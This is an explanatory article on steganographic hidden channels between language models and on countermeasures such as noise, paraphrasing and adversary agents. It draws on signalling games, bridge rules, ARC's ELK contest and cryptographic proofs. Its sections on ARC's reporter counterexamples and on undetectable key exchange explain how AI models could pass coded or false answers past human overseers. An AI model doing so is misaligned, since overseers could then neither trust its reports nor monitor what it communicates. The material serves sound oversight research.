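# Hidden codes in language-model communication games, and blocking them with noise, rewriting and adversary agents

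## Communication games and the messages hidden in them

A communication game is a task in which two players share one reward. The sender has information that the receiver lacks but must act on, and can convey it only through a message. Two language models play such a game whenever one passes findings or instructions to the other and they succeed or fail together.

People who run a communication game between two language models usually want to know what information the models exchange, so they have a person or another program, called the overseer, read the messages. This works only if a message means the same to the overseer as to the receiver. The models may develop a code that the overseer doesn't know, as some language models have done during play, or they may put information into features of a message that nobody thinks to check. A hidden channel is any feature of permitted behaviour that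 carries information past the overseer.

### The signalling game

The usual model of a communication game comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who wanted to explain in *Convention* (1969) how words can have their meanings by convention when nobody ever met to agree on them. Bertrand Russell, in a line quoted in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Convention* (2007), could hardly imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. Lewis answered that a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and that it sustains itself because nobody gains by departing from it alone. For example, people drive on the right because everyone else does, though the left would have served as well. Philosophers have since attacked nearly every clause of this definition, but it is arguably still the received view, according to *Convention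 for One* (2026).

In Lewis's signalling game, the signals have no meaning at the start. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) divides each round into four steps. The sender observes the state of the world, then picks a signal. The receiver, who sees the signal but not the state, picks an act, and then both players collect a payoff. In the simplest version, exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

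Suppose a prize is behind one of four doors, each equally likely. The sender sees which door it is and sends a circle, a square, a triangle or a star. The receiver then opens one door. A receiver who ignores the message will be right 25% of the time. To do better, the sender has to give different doors different symbols. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways to assign a symbol to each door, but most of them waste information. The receiver can get only one door right for each symbol in use, so the pair can win at most 50% of the time with two symbols and 75% with three. To win every round, they need a one-to-one code, in which each door has its own symbol. The sender has four symbols to choose from for the first door, three for the second, two for the third and one for the last, so there are 4! = 24 such codes.

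All 24 perfect codes give the same payoff. Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals* that payoffs do not change if sender and receiver swap the symbols in the same way, and this symmetry makes the meanings purely conventional. With eight doors and eight symbols, there are 40,320 perfect codes.

If the four symbols are instead the words "north", "east", "south" and "west", and the doors face those four directions, one of the 24 codes uses the words in their English sense. In each of the other 23, at least two words name the wrong door, and in nine of them all four do. An overseer who reads English will follow the first code and misread the rest. But the payoff depends only on where the prize is and which door the receiver opens, so the reward gives the players no reason to prefer the code that an outsider can read. W. V. Quine made the same point about ordinary language in the foreword to Lewis's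 book, writing that "big" could have meant "small" for all we care.

The players' existing language may still favour the readable code, even though the reward does not. Much research uses a referential game, in which the receiver must pick out the item the sender saw from a set of candidates, and the players often already know a language. *Reasoning in Reference Games* treats this as a signalling game whose signals already have a recognised meaning. Players who start with English start close to one of the 24 codes and may well stay there, although the payoff does not require it.

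A small bonus for plain language may not keep agents using it if they have already settled on another code. In *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (2008), Skyrms analyzes a game with two states in which one code carries no penalty and the opposite code carries a penalty of 0.3 per message for the sender, against a payoff of 1 for success. Both codes are stable. A sender who alone switches to the penalty-free code avoids the 0.3 penalty but loses the payoff of 1, because the receiver still reads messages by the old code. This result is about simple populations and doesn't apply directly to language models, but it suggests that a mild penalty on an unreadable code works better before the code has formed than after.

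Players can arrive at a code without planning one. Hu and colleagues describe the learning with urns. The sender keeps one urn for each state, with balls in a different colour for each signal, and draws a ball to decide what to send. The receiver keeps one urn for each signal and draws a ball to decide what to do. After a success, each player adds a ball of the colour just drawn. With two equally likely states and two signals, this procedure produces a perfect code with probability one. Hu and colleagues proved that with more states, such learners sometimes settle permanently on a code in which one signal covers several states or several signals cover one. In simulations by Jeffrey Barrett, urn learners missed a perfect code in 21.9% of runs with four states and four signals, and in 59.4% of runs with eight of each. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) found in *David Lewis in the Lab*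 that small groups of people also quickly developed shared meanings for signals without explicit agreement.

There may be no moment of collusion for an overseer to catch, since the code can develop from repeated success alone. But an overseer who can see both the doors and the messages can quickly work out a code this small. There are 24 candidate codes at the start. One winning round ties one symbol to one door and leaves six candidates, a second with a different door leaves two, and a third leaves one. Longer messages, codes that shift over time and outcomes that the overseer cannot see make the code much harder to work out.

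### What partners at a bridge table may tell each other

Contract bridge is a communication game that people have had to police for decades. Four players form two partnerships, and nobody sees a partner's cards. Before the play, the players hold an auction in which each bid is both an offer and information for the bidder's partner about the bidder's hand. Partners share a score, and their opponents hear everything. The rules of bridge distinguish four things that are easy to confuse.

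An open convention is an arbitrary code that everyone can look up. In bridge, for example, partners may agree that a bid in clubs has nothing to do with clubs and asks about another suit. Law 40 of the game, as given in *Partnership Understandings* from PZBS, the Polish bridge federation, allows this only if the pair makes its understandings available to its opponents. A player who answers an opponent's question about partner's bid must disclose everything that the partnership's agreements and experience convey about it.

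A private code is a mapping from symbols or wordings to meanings that the players share and outsiders lack. In bridge, an example is the same club bid with the explanation withheld. The Irish bridge association's regulations state, "Hidden understandings are unfair and illegal" (CBAI, 2024). The laws of bridge also account for codes that form through repeated play, as in the urn process, without anyone deliberately devising them. Law 40 covers understandings that partners reach "implicitly through mutual experience", and if a player keeps departing from the announced system, the departures become an understanding that the pair must disclose.

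Encryption differs in that an outsider can know the method and still be unable to read the message without the key. Bridge players can encrypt their signals in this way. A player's own hand tells her something about everybody else's, as Fischer and Wright (1993) explain, so the two defenders can sometimes both work out a fact about the deal that the declarer, the player they are trying to defeat, does not know. They can then announce openly that whether a high card encourages or discourages partner depends on that fact. In *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence*, the mathematician Peter Winkler lists "defensive signals that partner can understand but declarer cannot" among the things a pair can achieve without cheating. Because disclosing the method does not help the declarer read such signals, the World Bridge Federation goes beyond requiring disclosure and bans signals that depend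 on a key available only to the defenders, under a policy reproduced in Bridge Club Live's *Permitted Leads, Signals and Discards*.

Steganography hides a message, called the payload, inside an innocent-looking one, called the cover, so that nobody notices the hidden message exists. Suppose two bridge partners agree that a slow pass shows a better hand than a quick one. The pass is the cover, and the strength of the hand is the payload. Opponents who ask what the pass means will get a truthful answer but learn nothing about the signal. PZBS's *Communication, Tempo and Deception* gives the 2024 version of Law 73, which tries to prevent this by allowing partners to communicate only through calls and plays, without emphasis or mannerism and without intentional haste or hesitation.

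A private code in ordinary words may also be steganography, and this overlap matters for language models. If "north" means the south door, the message looks like an honest direction, and an overseer who doesn't notice the code can't refuse the message or ask for an explanation. An overseer can do both when the code uses invented symbols, because the message is visibly unreadable. Encryption is conspicuous in the same way. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) mentions a British police force that enciphered its radio traffic and found that criminals reacted to the mere presence of enciphered signals nearby.

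### The prisoners and the warden

The standard picture of steganography comes from a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons put forward in 1983. Two prisoners, whom later writers call Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. The warden checks every letter between them and passes only those that he can read and that look harmless, so they have to hide the plan in letters he will approve. In Anderson and Petitcolas's version, he sends both prisoners to solitary confinement if he detects any enciphered message. Anderson and Petitcolas also assume, as cryptographers generally do, that the warden knows the hiding method and that the prisoners' only advantage is a secret key they share.

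The United States and the Soviet Union were considering placing sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. The host country had to be able to read every report, and the country that owned the sensor had to be sure that the host had not forged any. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how a sensor could cheat. Each report would have two valid enciphered forms that decipher to the same text. The owner can tell which form the sensor sent, so the choice conveys one bit, a yes or a no. The host gets the text it expected from either form, so it cannot find the hidden bit by reading that text more carefully.

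The host in this story is a passive overseer, who only reads messages. An active overseer also alters them, as wartime postal censors did. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of censors who deleted the X's from lovers' letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments, in case the positions meant something. One changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the plain meaning but broke the code, and the reply exposed it, because only someone for whom the exact word carried a message would need to ask. Machines can alter sound recordings in a similar way. Anderson and Petitcolas deleted about one sample in 500 from classical music and duplicated about as many others. Listeners in their laboratory could hear no difference, but the changes disrupted a typical scheme for hiding copyright marks.

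Altering messages has limits. The treaty host could not change the sensor's reports without making them look like forgeries. In the game with the four doors, the symbol is the whole message, with no separate cover message to preserve, so an active overseer who replaces the star with a random symbol destroys both the private code and the pair's legitimate success. Altering messages does little harm to the task only when the payload sits in details that the task does not need.

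Many details of a message can hide a channel, which requires only a choice that the sender can make freely and the receiver can observe. The choice can be between words, such as "dead" and "deceased", or between orders of a list, since three items can be arranged in six ways. The length of a message can carry information if an even number of words means one thing and an odd number another. So can its timing, as bridge players know. When two moves in a game are equally good, a player can inform a partner without words by choosing between them, just as Simmons's sensor did by choosing between two valid ciphers. Layout can also carry information. Anderson and Petitcolas report that Margaret Thatcher apparently had ministers' word processors encode their users' identities in the spaces between words, to trace leaks to the press. Information theory and cryptography address how much a given channel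 can carry (its capacity) and whether anyone can prove it secure.

Three kinds of countermeasure aim to block hidden channels between AI models. Noise injection randomly changes a message between sender and receiver, which is meant to break codes that depend on exact details. Rewriting and relabelling deliberately change the form of messages. This can be done with a paraphraser, a model that rewords each message and is meant to keep its meaning, or through augmentation, in which the players train or play on randomly reworded or relabelled messages so that arbitrary codes stop being useful. An adversary agent is another model in the game, with its own reward for decoding, detecting or disrupting the hidden channel.

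## The argument that a helpful message can carry a second one

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting an AI model to report facts that people cannot check. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Sixteen of the winning entries shared the basic idea of rewarding a model for answers that help a second AI. ARC objected that the help might come from a message hidden in the answers, in which case people reading them would learn nothing new.

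### The reporter game

The contest built on an earlier ARC report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes in camera video and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond stays on its pedestal. But some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. The predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera would show unless its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, reflected the tampering.

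Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads these activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when people most need the reporter.

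Contestants looked for a reward that would favour the direct translator. Suppose two futures produce identical video, but the diamond is safe in one, while in the other a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers "yes" in both cases, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. Some contestants proposed rewarding answers that vary more. But a dishonest reporter can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's activations as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video.

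Adding a second AI was a way to reward only useful variation. The second AI receives the reporter's answers and uses them in its own task, and the reporter gets more reward when the second AI does well. The most common task was to guess the predictor's activations, while others were to predict later observations or defend the sensors against tampering. All of these are communication games, with the reporter as sender, the second AI as receiver and the people who read the answers as overseers. Contestants expected honest answers to win because a true description of the room would help the receiver more than a description of what people believe. A receiver with limited computing power would also struggle to use answers that depend on a random seed.

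### Codes in wording and codes in facts

ARC's first counterexample was a reporter that hides information in its phrasing. For example, it could answer "Yes, it's still there" when the diamond is safe and "It's still there, yes" when the diamond is gone. The receiver learns the truth from the word order, while people take both answers to mean the diamond is safe. A human simulator that uses this code can get as much reward as a direct translator, so the reward no longer favours honesty.

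The number of possible hidden messages grows quickly with the length of the answer. If an answer has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, it has 2^10, or 1,024, versions that mean the same thing to a human reader. By choosing among them, a sender can pass 10 bits of hidden information, while the visible answer to a yes-or-no question conveys at most 1 bit. With twenty such places, there are more than a million versions.

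The reporter can also hide information in its answers. People cannot settle every question that the reporter can, so nobody can mark it down for answering the unsettled ones according to a code. This may even score better than honesty, because coded answers can carry more information. Suppose there are 100 such yes-or-no questions, all independent, and the true answer to each is "yes" 10% of the time. Honest answers carry about 47 bits in total, because the receiver could have guessed most of them. Answers that are "yes" half the time, in a pattern that encodes other details of the activations, can carry 100 bits. The Alignment Research Center considered both kinds of channel essentially always available, and gave only an honourable mention and $1,000 to proposals that these channels defeated.

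The better entries included fixes. Some stripped out everything in an answer except its meaning, or asked only questions with few possible answers. That removes most of the room to hide a message in the wording, but a hundred yes-or-no answers can still carry 100 bits. Another fix was to check the answers for consistency. A reporter that says the diamond is in the vault cannot also say it is in the robber's bag, so it can no longer make up each answer separately.

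ARC's harder counterexample passes the consistency checks. The reporter picks a complete possible world that fits the video, answers every question as if that world were real, and encodes the hidden message in its choice of world. For instance, events on the dark side of the moon have no bearing on the vault, so the reporter can describe them in any way and stay consistent. People could avoid irrelevant questions, but relevant ones can be just as open. If someone may have tampered with the camera, the video establishes very little about the room, including whether the tampering happened. The reporter can then use even the answer people most need to encode part of the message.

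ARC was less confident about this counterexample, because inventing a coherent false world that fits a message might take too much computation. It called the idea that a model could do this efficiently a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption", and gave prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to proposals that failed only because of this counterexample.

### What the argument assumes

The same argument applies to any communication game in which the sender has choices that make no difference to the overseer, the sender and receiver can settle on what those choices mean, and the reward rises with the amount of information that reaches the receiver.

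Free choices of wording are easy to find, but counting synonyms overstates how much they can carry. In *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Alex Ray (2022) gives "I'm hungry" and "My stomach is grumbling" as two ways to convey roughly the same thing. A commenter replied that people read emotional states and individual differences into such wordings, so they are not fully interchangeable. Writers also use some synonyms far more than others. If they choose one of a pair 99% of the time, a sender who keeps to that proportion to avoid standing out can pass only about 0.08 bits with that choice. Ten two-way choices carry 10 bits only if both options are equally common in each, though a single bit is enough to reveal whether the diamond is gone.

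The reporter and the second AI can come to share a code by training together. ARC notes that arbitrary conventions for reading the answers are computationally simple. The pair could also build up a code one word choice at a time. Choosing between two synonyms is a signalling game with two signals, and urn learners always find a perfect code for a game that small if the two states are equally likely. Ten such games with one shared reward are harder, because a success doesn't show which of the ten choices helped. If the receiver never learns, the pair cannot develop a code together, but the sender might still find odd wordings that the receiver happens to respond to.

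A hidden message can earn extra reward when the open message is too short or too restricted to hold everything useful. In the game with four doors, "north" tells the receiver everything it needs, so a hidden message would add no reward. A commenter on Ray's post made a similar point about models that reason in writing, noting that a model that already has the answer can just state it. The commenter made an exception for a model that reads a passage, makes notes, and later has to answer a question from the notes alone, where any extra detail in the notes may help. Guessing activations is an extreme case, since activations contain far more information than a few answers about a diamond can openly convey.

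### Entropy penalties, rewriting and swapped partners

One prize-winning team proposed an entropy penalty, which penalizes the reporter for answers that are hard to predict. This makes sense against codes in wording, because an honest reporter can use the same synonym every time and lose nothing, while a reporter that sends 10 bits through its choice of synonyms is penalized for all 10. The penalty works if the reporter loses more reward for each hidden bit than it gains by sending it.

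A reader of the proposal doubted that steganography had such a simple solution. The team said it was assuming that coded answers are less predictable than true ones, and agreed that the penalty does not deal with ARC's harder counterexample. To see why, suppose that tampering happens in 10% of cases, so honest answers about it have an entropy of about 0.47 bits. If a reporter announces tampering in a different 10% of cases to signal something else, its answers have the same entropy and receive the same penalty.

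Another contestant set out several remedies in a comment on Ray's post. One was to pass each message through a paraphraser. If the paraphraser chooses its own synonyms, the sender's choices never reach the receiver. But even a perfect paraphraser would preserve the message's claims, including false ones, so it would not remove a code carried by those claims. Experiments with language models have since measured how much information survives rewriting. The contestant also suggested giving the sender a few extra symbols outside language, which people would study closely. The contestant hoped the sender would use these symbols, rather than its wording, to convey information that is hard to put into words.

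The same contestant proposed swapping partners. Several models train separately, and each has to act on messages from the others. A third model should understand English but not a code that one pair has developed. The contestant conceded that the models would eventually converge on a common code if they kept training together. A later refinement was to train each model to write only what both another model and its own earlier version would have been likely to write. New codes could then spread only where two models happened to hide information in the same way. But the models would still be able to hide information, and might start doing so again soon after this training ended.

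Swapping also cannot remove falsehoods that all the models share. ARC raised this problem about a related proposal to train many reporters and select those that agree with each other. Agreement helps only if some reporters are already honest. Human simulators all imitate the same people, so they may well agree more than direct translators do.

Ray replied that several of these remedies reduce the capacity of the hidden channel, as adding noise also does. But Ray thought it premature to work on remedies before anyone had demonstrated and measured the problem.

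### Whether training finds a code

Argument alone cannot show that models will hide information in this way. ARC deliberately asked for methods that work even in the worst case, and its *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". A counterexample shows that a reporter with a hidden code could match or beat an honest one, but not that training would produce such a reporter. Training changes a model in small steps, so a code that helps only once the receiver understands it might never develop.

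Ray described how a hidden code could start by accident, without planning, as with the urns. A language model that writes out its reasoning and then reads it back is both sender and receiver. Suppose the model sees a hint at the first step of its reasoning but not at later steps. The trainers sample many chains of reasoning, keep those that end in success, and train the model on them. At first the model chooses between synonyms at random. By chance, some choices correlate with the hint in the successful chains, and further training strengthens the link.

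Trainers usually also penalise a model for moving away from the word probabilities of the original model. A commenter objected that this penalty falls on every shift in wording, including shifts between phrases that people consider equivalent. Ray answered that the size of the penalty varies. If the original model is evenly split between two synonyms, letting a hidden bit choose the word adds a penalty of 1 bit. If the split is 99 to 1, the penalty averages about 3.3 bits. Training would therefore push a code towards the evenly split choices. The commenter expected the opposite, arguing that language models hold to grammar more firmly than to content. Changing what the text openly states may therefore be the way to use a hint with the smallest penalty. The exchange ended with the remark that "these feel like empirical questions".

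Another commenter suggested testing whether the model performs worse when its reasoning is reworded. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic later applied this test to something close to the contestants' most common game. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), they trained one language model, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into a short text, and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from the text. The reward depends only on how well the rebuilt activation matches the original, so it doesn't require the text to be readable or true.

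In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Training can therefore produce codes that people cannot read, but these were not steganography because gibberish is easy to notice. The researchers then started both models on plain-English summaries, and the text stayed readable. Paraphrasing it, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which is evidence against a code in the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think that enough optimisation would probably produce steganography, but they have not seen it in their runs.

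Paraphrasing a message cannot rule out a code carried by its false statements, because the paraphrase keeps those statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes a relevant experiment in which researchers started a verbalizer for a smaller model on deliberately false descriptions. After training, 99.3% of its claims about the source text were still wrong, compared with 92.4% for a verbalizer with a normal start. Yet the reconstructor could recover 68% of the variation in the activations from its descriptions, compared with 70% for the normal verbalizer.

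The false claims may have worked as a code, varying with the source text in a pattern that the reconstructor learned to read. Or the reconstructor may have relied mostly on the few true details, since even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A side experiment favours the second explanation: a verbalizer that started only on the part of the description about the last word reached 67%. Swapping partners could help to decide between the two explanations, because a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer should miss a pattern known only to the verbalizer and its training partner. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses this kind of check, scoring each description with both the verbalizer's training partner and an independent reconstructor.

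## What information theory and cryptography prove about hidden channels

Paraphrasing a text and shuffling its points can show that one pair of models isn't hiding a message in its wording, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible code, as long as its assumptions hold. Information theorists and cryptographers have proved how well a sender can hide a message from an overseer who reads everything, and how much of the message survives if the overseer also changes the text.

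### Measuring what a message carries

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A prize behind one of four equally likely doors has an entropy of 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions always find it. Mutual information is the average amount by which a message reduces this uncertainty:

I(M; X) = H(M) − H(M | X)

M is what the sender knows, X is the message, and H(M | X) is the uncertainty about M that remains for someone who has seen the message and knows the code. In the game with four doors, a one-to-one code removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If the sender uses one symbol for the first two doors and another for the last two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

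All 24 perfect codes have the same mutual information, whether or not an outsider can read them, so the measure is useful to an overseer who doesn't know the code. If the mutual information is zero, no receiver can learn anything about M from the message, whatever the code. The calculation has to treat any secret key as known to the receiver, because an encrypted message can look unrelated to its contents without the key.

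### Messages that leave no statistical trace

An overseer who can't read a hidden message may still notice that the text looks odd. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure this, which Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) use in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*. Let P(x) be the probability of each message x when the sender has nothing to hide, and Q(x) its probability when the sender is hiding a payload. The divergence between the two, summed over all possible messages, is

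D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is the average evidence, in bits, that an innocent message gives an overseer trying to tell innocent senders from those using a hidden code. Each bit doubles the odds that the sender is innocent. Suppose writers prefer "dead" to "deceased" 99% of the time, and a sender uses a random-looking hidden bit to choose between them, so that each appears half the time. The divergence is about 0.92 bits per choice, and an overseer will notice the difference after a handful of choices. If writers are split 60 to 40, the divergence is only 0.03 bits and the overseer needs far more text. If they are evenly split, it is zero. Cachin calls a method with zero divergence perfectly secure, because no statistical test or human reader can tell coded text from innocent text, however much they have.

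That definition allows the overseer unlimited computing power. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, ask for less, and define security through a game. The overseer, whom they call the warden, faces a box that either hides payloads in its messages or produces innocent ones, and has to guess which. The warden knows the hiding method, the usual distribution of messages and the conversation so far, and may even choose the payloads. Only the key is secret. The warden's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

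advantage = | Pr(answers "hidden" when there are payloads) − Pr(answers "hidden" when there are none) |

A warden who answers "hidden" for 53% of the boxes with payloads and 51% of the boxes without them has an advantage of 0.02. The method is secure if no warden with a feasible amount of computing time can get more than a negligible advantage.

Hopper and colleagues proved that secure methods of hiding information exist if one-way functions exist and the messages are somewhat unpredictable. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography already assumes that they exist. Hopper and colleagues measure unpredictability by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely message. An even choice between two words has a min-entropy of 1 bit, and a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.014 bits. A message that everyone can predict exactly has zero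 min-entropy, so nothing can be hidden in it.

Finally, the sender must be able to generate new innocent messages that fit the current point in the conversation. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions. A person who has written one version of a letter may be unable to write a second that is independent of the first, and "a real-world warden would use this to his advantage". Language models meet this requirement much better because they can continue the same conversation any number of times.

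### Perfect hiding in machine-written text

For years, cryptographers could meet Cachin's stricter standard only for simple kinds of cover. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a method for any source in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The sender needs to know how far back the dependence goes, but not the probabilities. In human writing, that distance has no fixed limit.

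A language model calculates an explicit probability for every possible next word. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used these probabilities to hide messages with perfect security in text from any distribution. They proved that a method is perfectly secure exactly when it comes from a coupling of the encrypted payload and the cover text, which is a joint distribution that links the two without changing how often each value of either occurs. The payload influences which text the sender produces, but averaged over all payloads, each text appears as often as it would if the model were writing without a hidden message.

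Many couplings are possible, and some are useless. If the text has nothing to do with the payload, security is perfect and the receiver learns nothing. The best coupling follows from another way to write mutual information. With E for the encrypted payload and T for the text,

I(E; T) = H(E) + H(T) − H(E, T)

The first two terms are fixed, so the sender passes the most information by minimizing the joint entropy H(E, T). Finding the exact minimum takes too much computation for large problems, but fast approximations come within one bit of it and keep the security exact.

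Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their method on text from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and on models that generate speech and images. The measured divergence was about as small as the computer's rounding errors. Three earlier methods had divergences many orders of magnitude larger and generally passed fewer bits per step. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the new method makes some decoding errors and is slow with a vocabulary as large as a language model's. Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, relied on computational security and showed how to hide an arbitrary payload in a model's response without lowering the quality of the text.

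*Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that a sender with perfect security, as Cachin defines it, can hide no more information than the entropy of the cover. A lopsided choice between synonyms therefore carries little information if the sender keeps to the usual proportions. A sender can hide much more in varied text than in formulaic text.

The guarantee depends on a secret key that sender and receiver already share, and on exact knowledge of the cover distribution. In Quanta Magazine's article *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* (2023), Cachin said that nobody could simulate human writing exactly enough. Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media, agreed that a perfect model of human-made media will never exist, but thought machine-made content could change this: "Everything depends on what will be typical." When two language models play a game,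 the overseer expects machine-written text, so Cachin's objection mostly doesn't apply.

Communication games pose a different difficulty. The receiver has to reproduce the probabilities from which the sender chose, and these depend on everything in the sender's context. By design, the sender knows something the receiver doesn't, so the receiver can seldom reproduce the probabilities exactly, and the simplest version of the scheme fails.

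The proofs also assume a program that controls how words are drawn. A language model normally produces only the probabilities, and separate software uses them to pick each word at random. To use such a scheme, a model would have to do the calculations internally or run code. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that access to tools makes hidden channels easier to build. The proofs show that undetectable codes exist, but they don't establish whether training or repeated play would lead a model to one.

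### Agreeing on a key in front of the overseer

Two models that start without a shared key may be able to create one. In an ordinary key exchange, two parties exchange public messages and arrive at the same secret number, which an observer could work out only with an infeasible amount of computing. Von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* (2004) showed how to hide the exchange itself inside innocent-looking messages. An overseer with unlimited computing power could break such a scheme, so it can never meet Cachin's standard, but it can be secure against any realistic overseer.

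Earlier schemes needed each message to be very unpredictable, and stronger security required even more unpredictability. AI agents often exchange short replies that leave little choice. *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* (Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2026) proves that short messages are enough if sufficiently many of them have at least a fixed amount of min-entropy, which can be small. The result still holds when agents adapt each message to the last one and have private contexts that their partners can't see, so these features of communication games are no longer an obstacle.

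A short message can't reliably carry a hidden bit, because sometimes no plausible wording carries the right one. Ordinary key exchange fails if some bits are wrong, so Vaikuntanathan and Zamir designed a key exchange that tolerates a constant rate of errors. Its public messages look like coin flips, so they can pass for free choices of wording. They also proved that several simpler designs are impossible or easy to attack. Once the agents share a key, their hidden conversation can use almost all the entropy of their honest messages.

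The overseer in this proof knows both models, the protocol and the agents' private contexts, and still can't tell from the transcript whether a hidden conversation took place. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir conclude that auditing transcripts alone cannot rule out covert coordination. Their result also weakens the case for swapping partners, since two agents that have never met could create a new key in every conversation. But both agents would have to follow the same key-exchange protocol, which they would need to have learned from a common source or arrived at separately. The proof also assumes that the overseer reads messages without changing them.

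### Altering the message

Suppose the overseer turns the sender's message X into a new message Y, without knowing what the sender knows, M, or any secret key. The data-processing inequality then applies:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

Rewriting a message cannot add information about M, and if rewriting destroys some, the receiver cannot recover it from Y by any method.

The two sides can be equal, in which case the rewriting achieves nothing. In the game with four doors, an overseer who swaps circles and stars in every message destroys no information, and the receiver only has to learn the swapped code. Drawing a new random relabelling of the four symbols each round works much better, because the receiver is then equally likely to see any symbol, whichever door hides the prize. But this can fail for longer messages if the overseer applies the same relabelling to every symbol in a message. "Circle, circle"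 may become "star, star" but never "star, square", so the sender can still send one bit by choosing whether to repeat a symbol.

An ideal paraphraser would extract a message's meaning, Z, and write a new message, Y, from Z alone. Applying the inequality again gives I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; Z). Such a paraphraser would remove any code in the wording, but a code in the claims could survive in full.

Real paraphrasers may let some of the original wording through. Information theory can say how much a sender could do with what remains.

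### How much noise is enough

Suppose each free choice in a message carries one hidden bit, and the overseer's changes flip each bit independently with probability p. This is the binary symmetric channel, one of the standard examples of information theory. Its capacity is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If the overseer flips 11% of the bits, H(p) is 0.11 × 3.18 + 0.89 × 0.17, or about 0.5, so the capacity is about half a bit per choice. At 40%, H(p) is 0.971, so the capacity falls to 0.029 bits per choice. The table gives the number of choices a sender would need to send 20 hidden bits at full capacity.

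| Share of hidden bits flipped | Capacity per choice (bits) | Choices needed for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 40 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 690 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | 2,770 |
| 49% | 0.00029 | 69,300 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Codes approach the capacity limit only over long messages, so a short message needs more choices than capacity implies to arrive reliably. Flipping more than half the bits is counterproductive, because if the overseer flipped every bit, the receiver could reverse them all and read the message perfectly.

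Senders overcome noise with redundancy. The simplest way is to repeat a bit and let the receiver take a majority vote. If noise flips 40% of the bits, a receiver who sees 101 copies of one bit will get it right about 98% of the time. Better codes, like those used in phones and satellites, spread many bits over many choices.

A paraphraser that picks between two synonyms at random keeps the original word half the time, so if it does this for 80% of the words that carry hidden bits, it flips only 40% of the bits. A sender with ten two-way choices per answer could then pass 20 bits in about 69 answers. The paraphraser closes the channel only if it picks every one of these words at random. If the overseer instead blanked out 80% of the words, the receiver would know which bits were missing, and the capacity would be 0.2 bits per choice, about seven times the capacity under paraphrasing.

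Hopper and colleagues proved a more general result about wardens who replace messages. A warden free to make any substitution can send a fresh innocent message every time, so the receiver learns nothing. Usually the warden has to preserve something, such as the meaning, so that legitimate communication can continue. For each possible output, the original messages that the rules let the warden turn into it have a total probability, and δ is the largest of these totals. If δ is 1, the warden can replace every message with the same output, which closes the hidden channel. If δ is less than 1, a sender can pass nearly log₂(1/δ) hidden bits per message, and no general-purpose method can guarantee more.

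For example, suppose an honest sender would express one of ten equally likely meanings, and the warden may change everything except the meaning. Then δ is 0.1, and the sender can pass about 3.3 bits per message by choosing the meaning. If one meaning has a probability of 90%, δ is 0.9 and the guaranteed rate falls to 0.15 bits. The proof relies on assumptions that strongly favor the players: they share a key and a way to generate the same innocent messages, they know the warden's rules, and the warden can't drop or reorder messages.

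Noise therefore slows a hidden channel and forces the sender to repeat itself, but the channel closes only when the receiver's text no longer depends on the sender's free choices. Whether slowing it is enough depends on what the sender wants to pass. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson discussed a related problem, in which a company lets an outside program process its confidential data and the program's owner receives a bill. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. Lampson advised reducing the capacity of any such channels that people couldn't remove.

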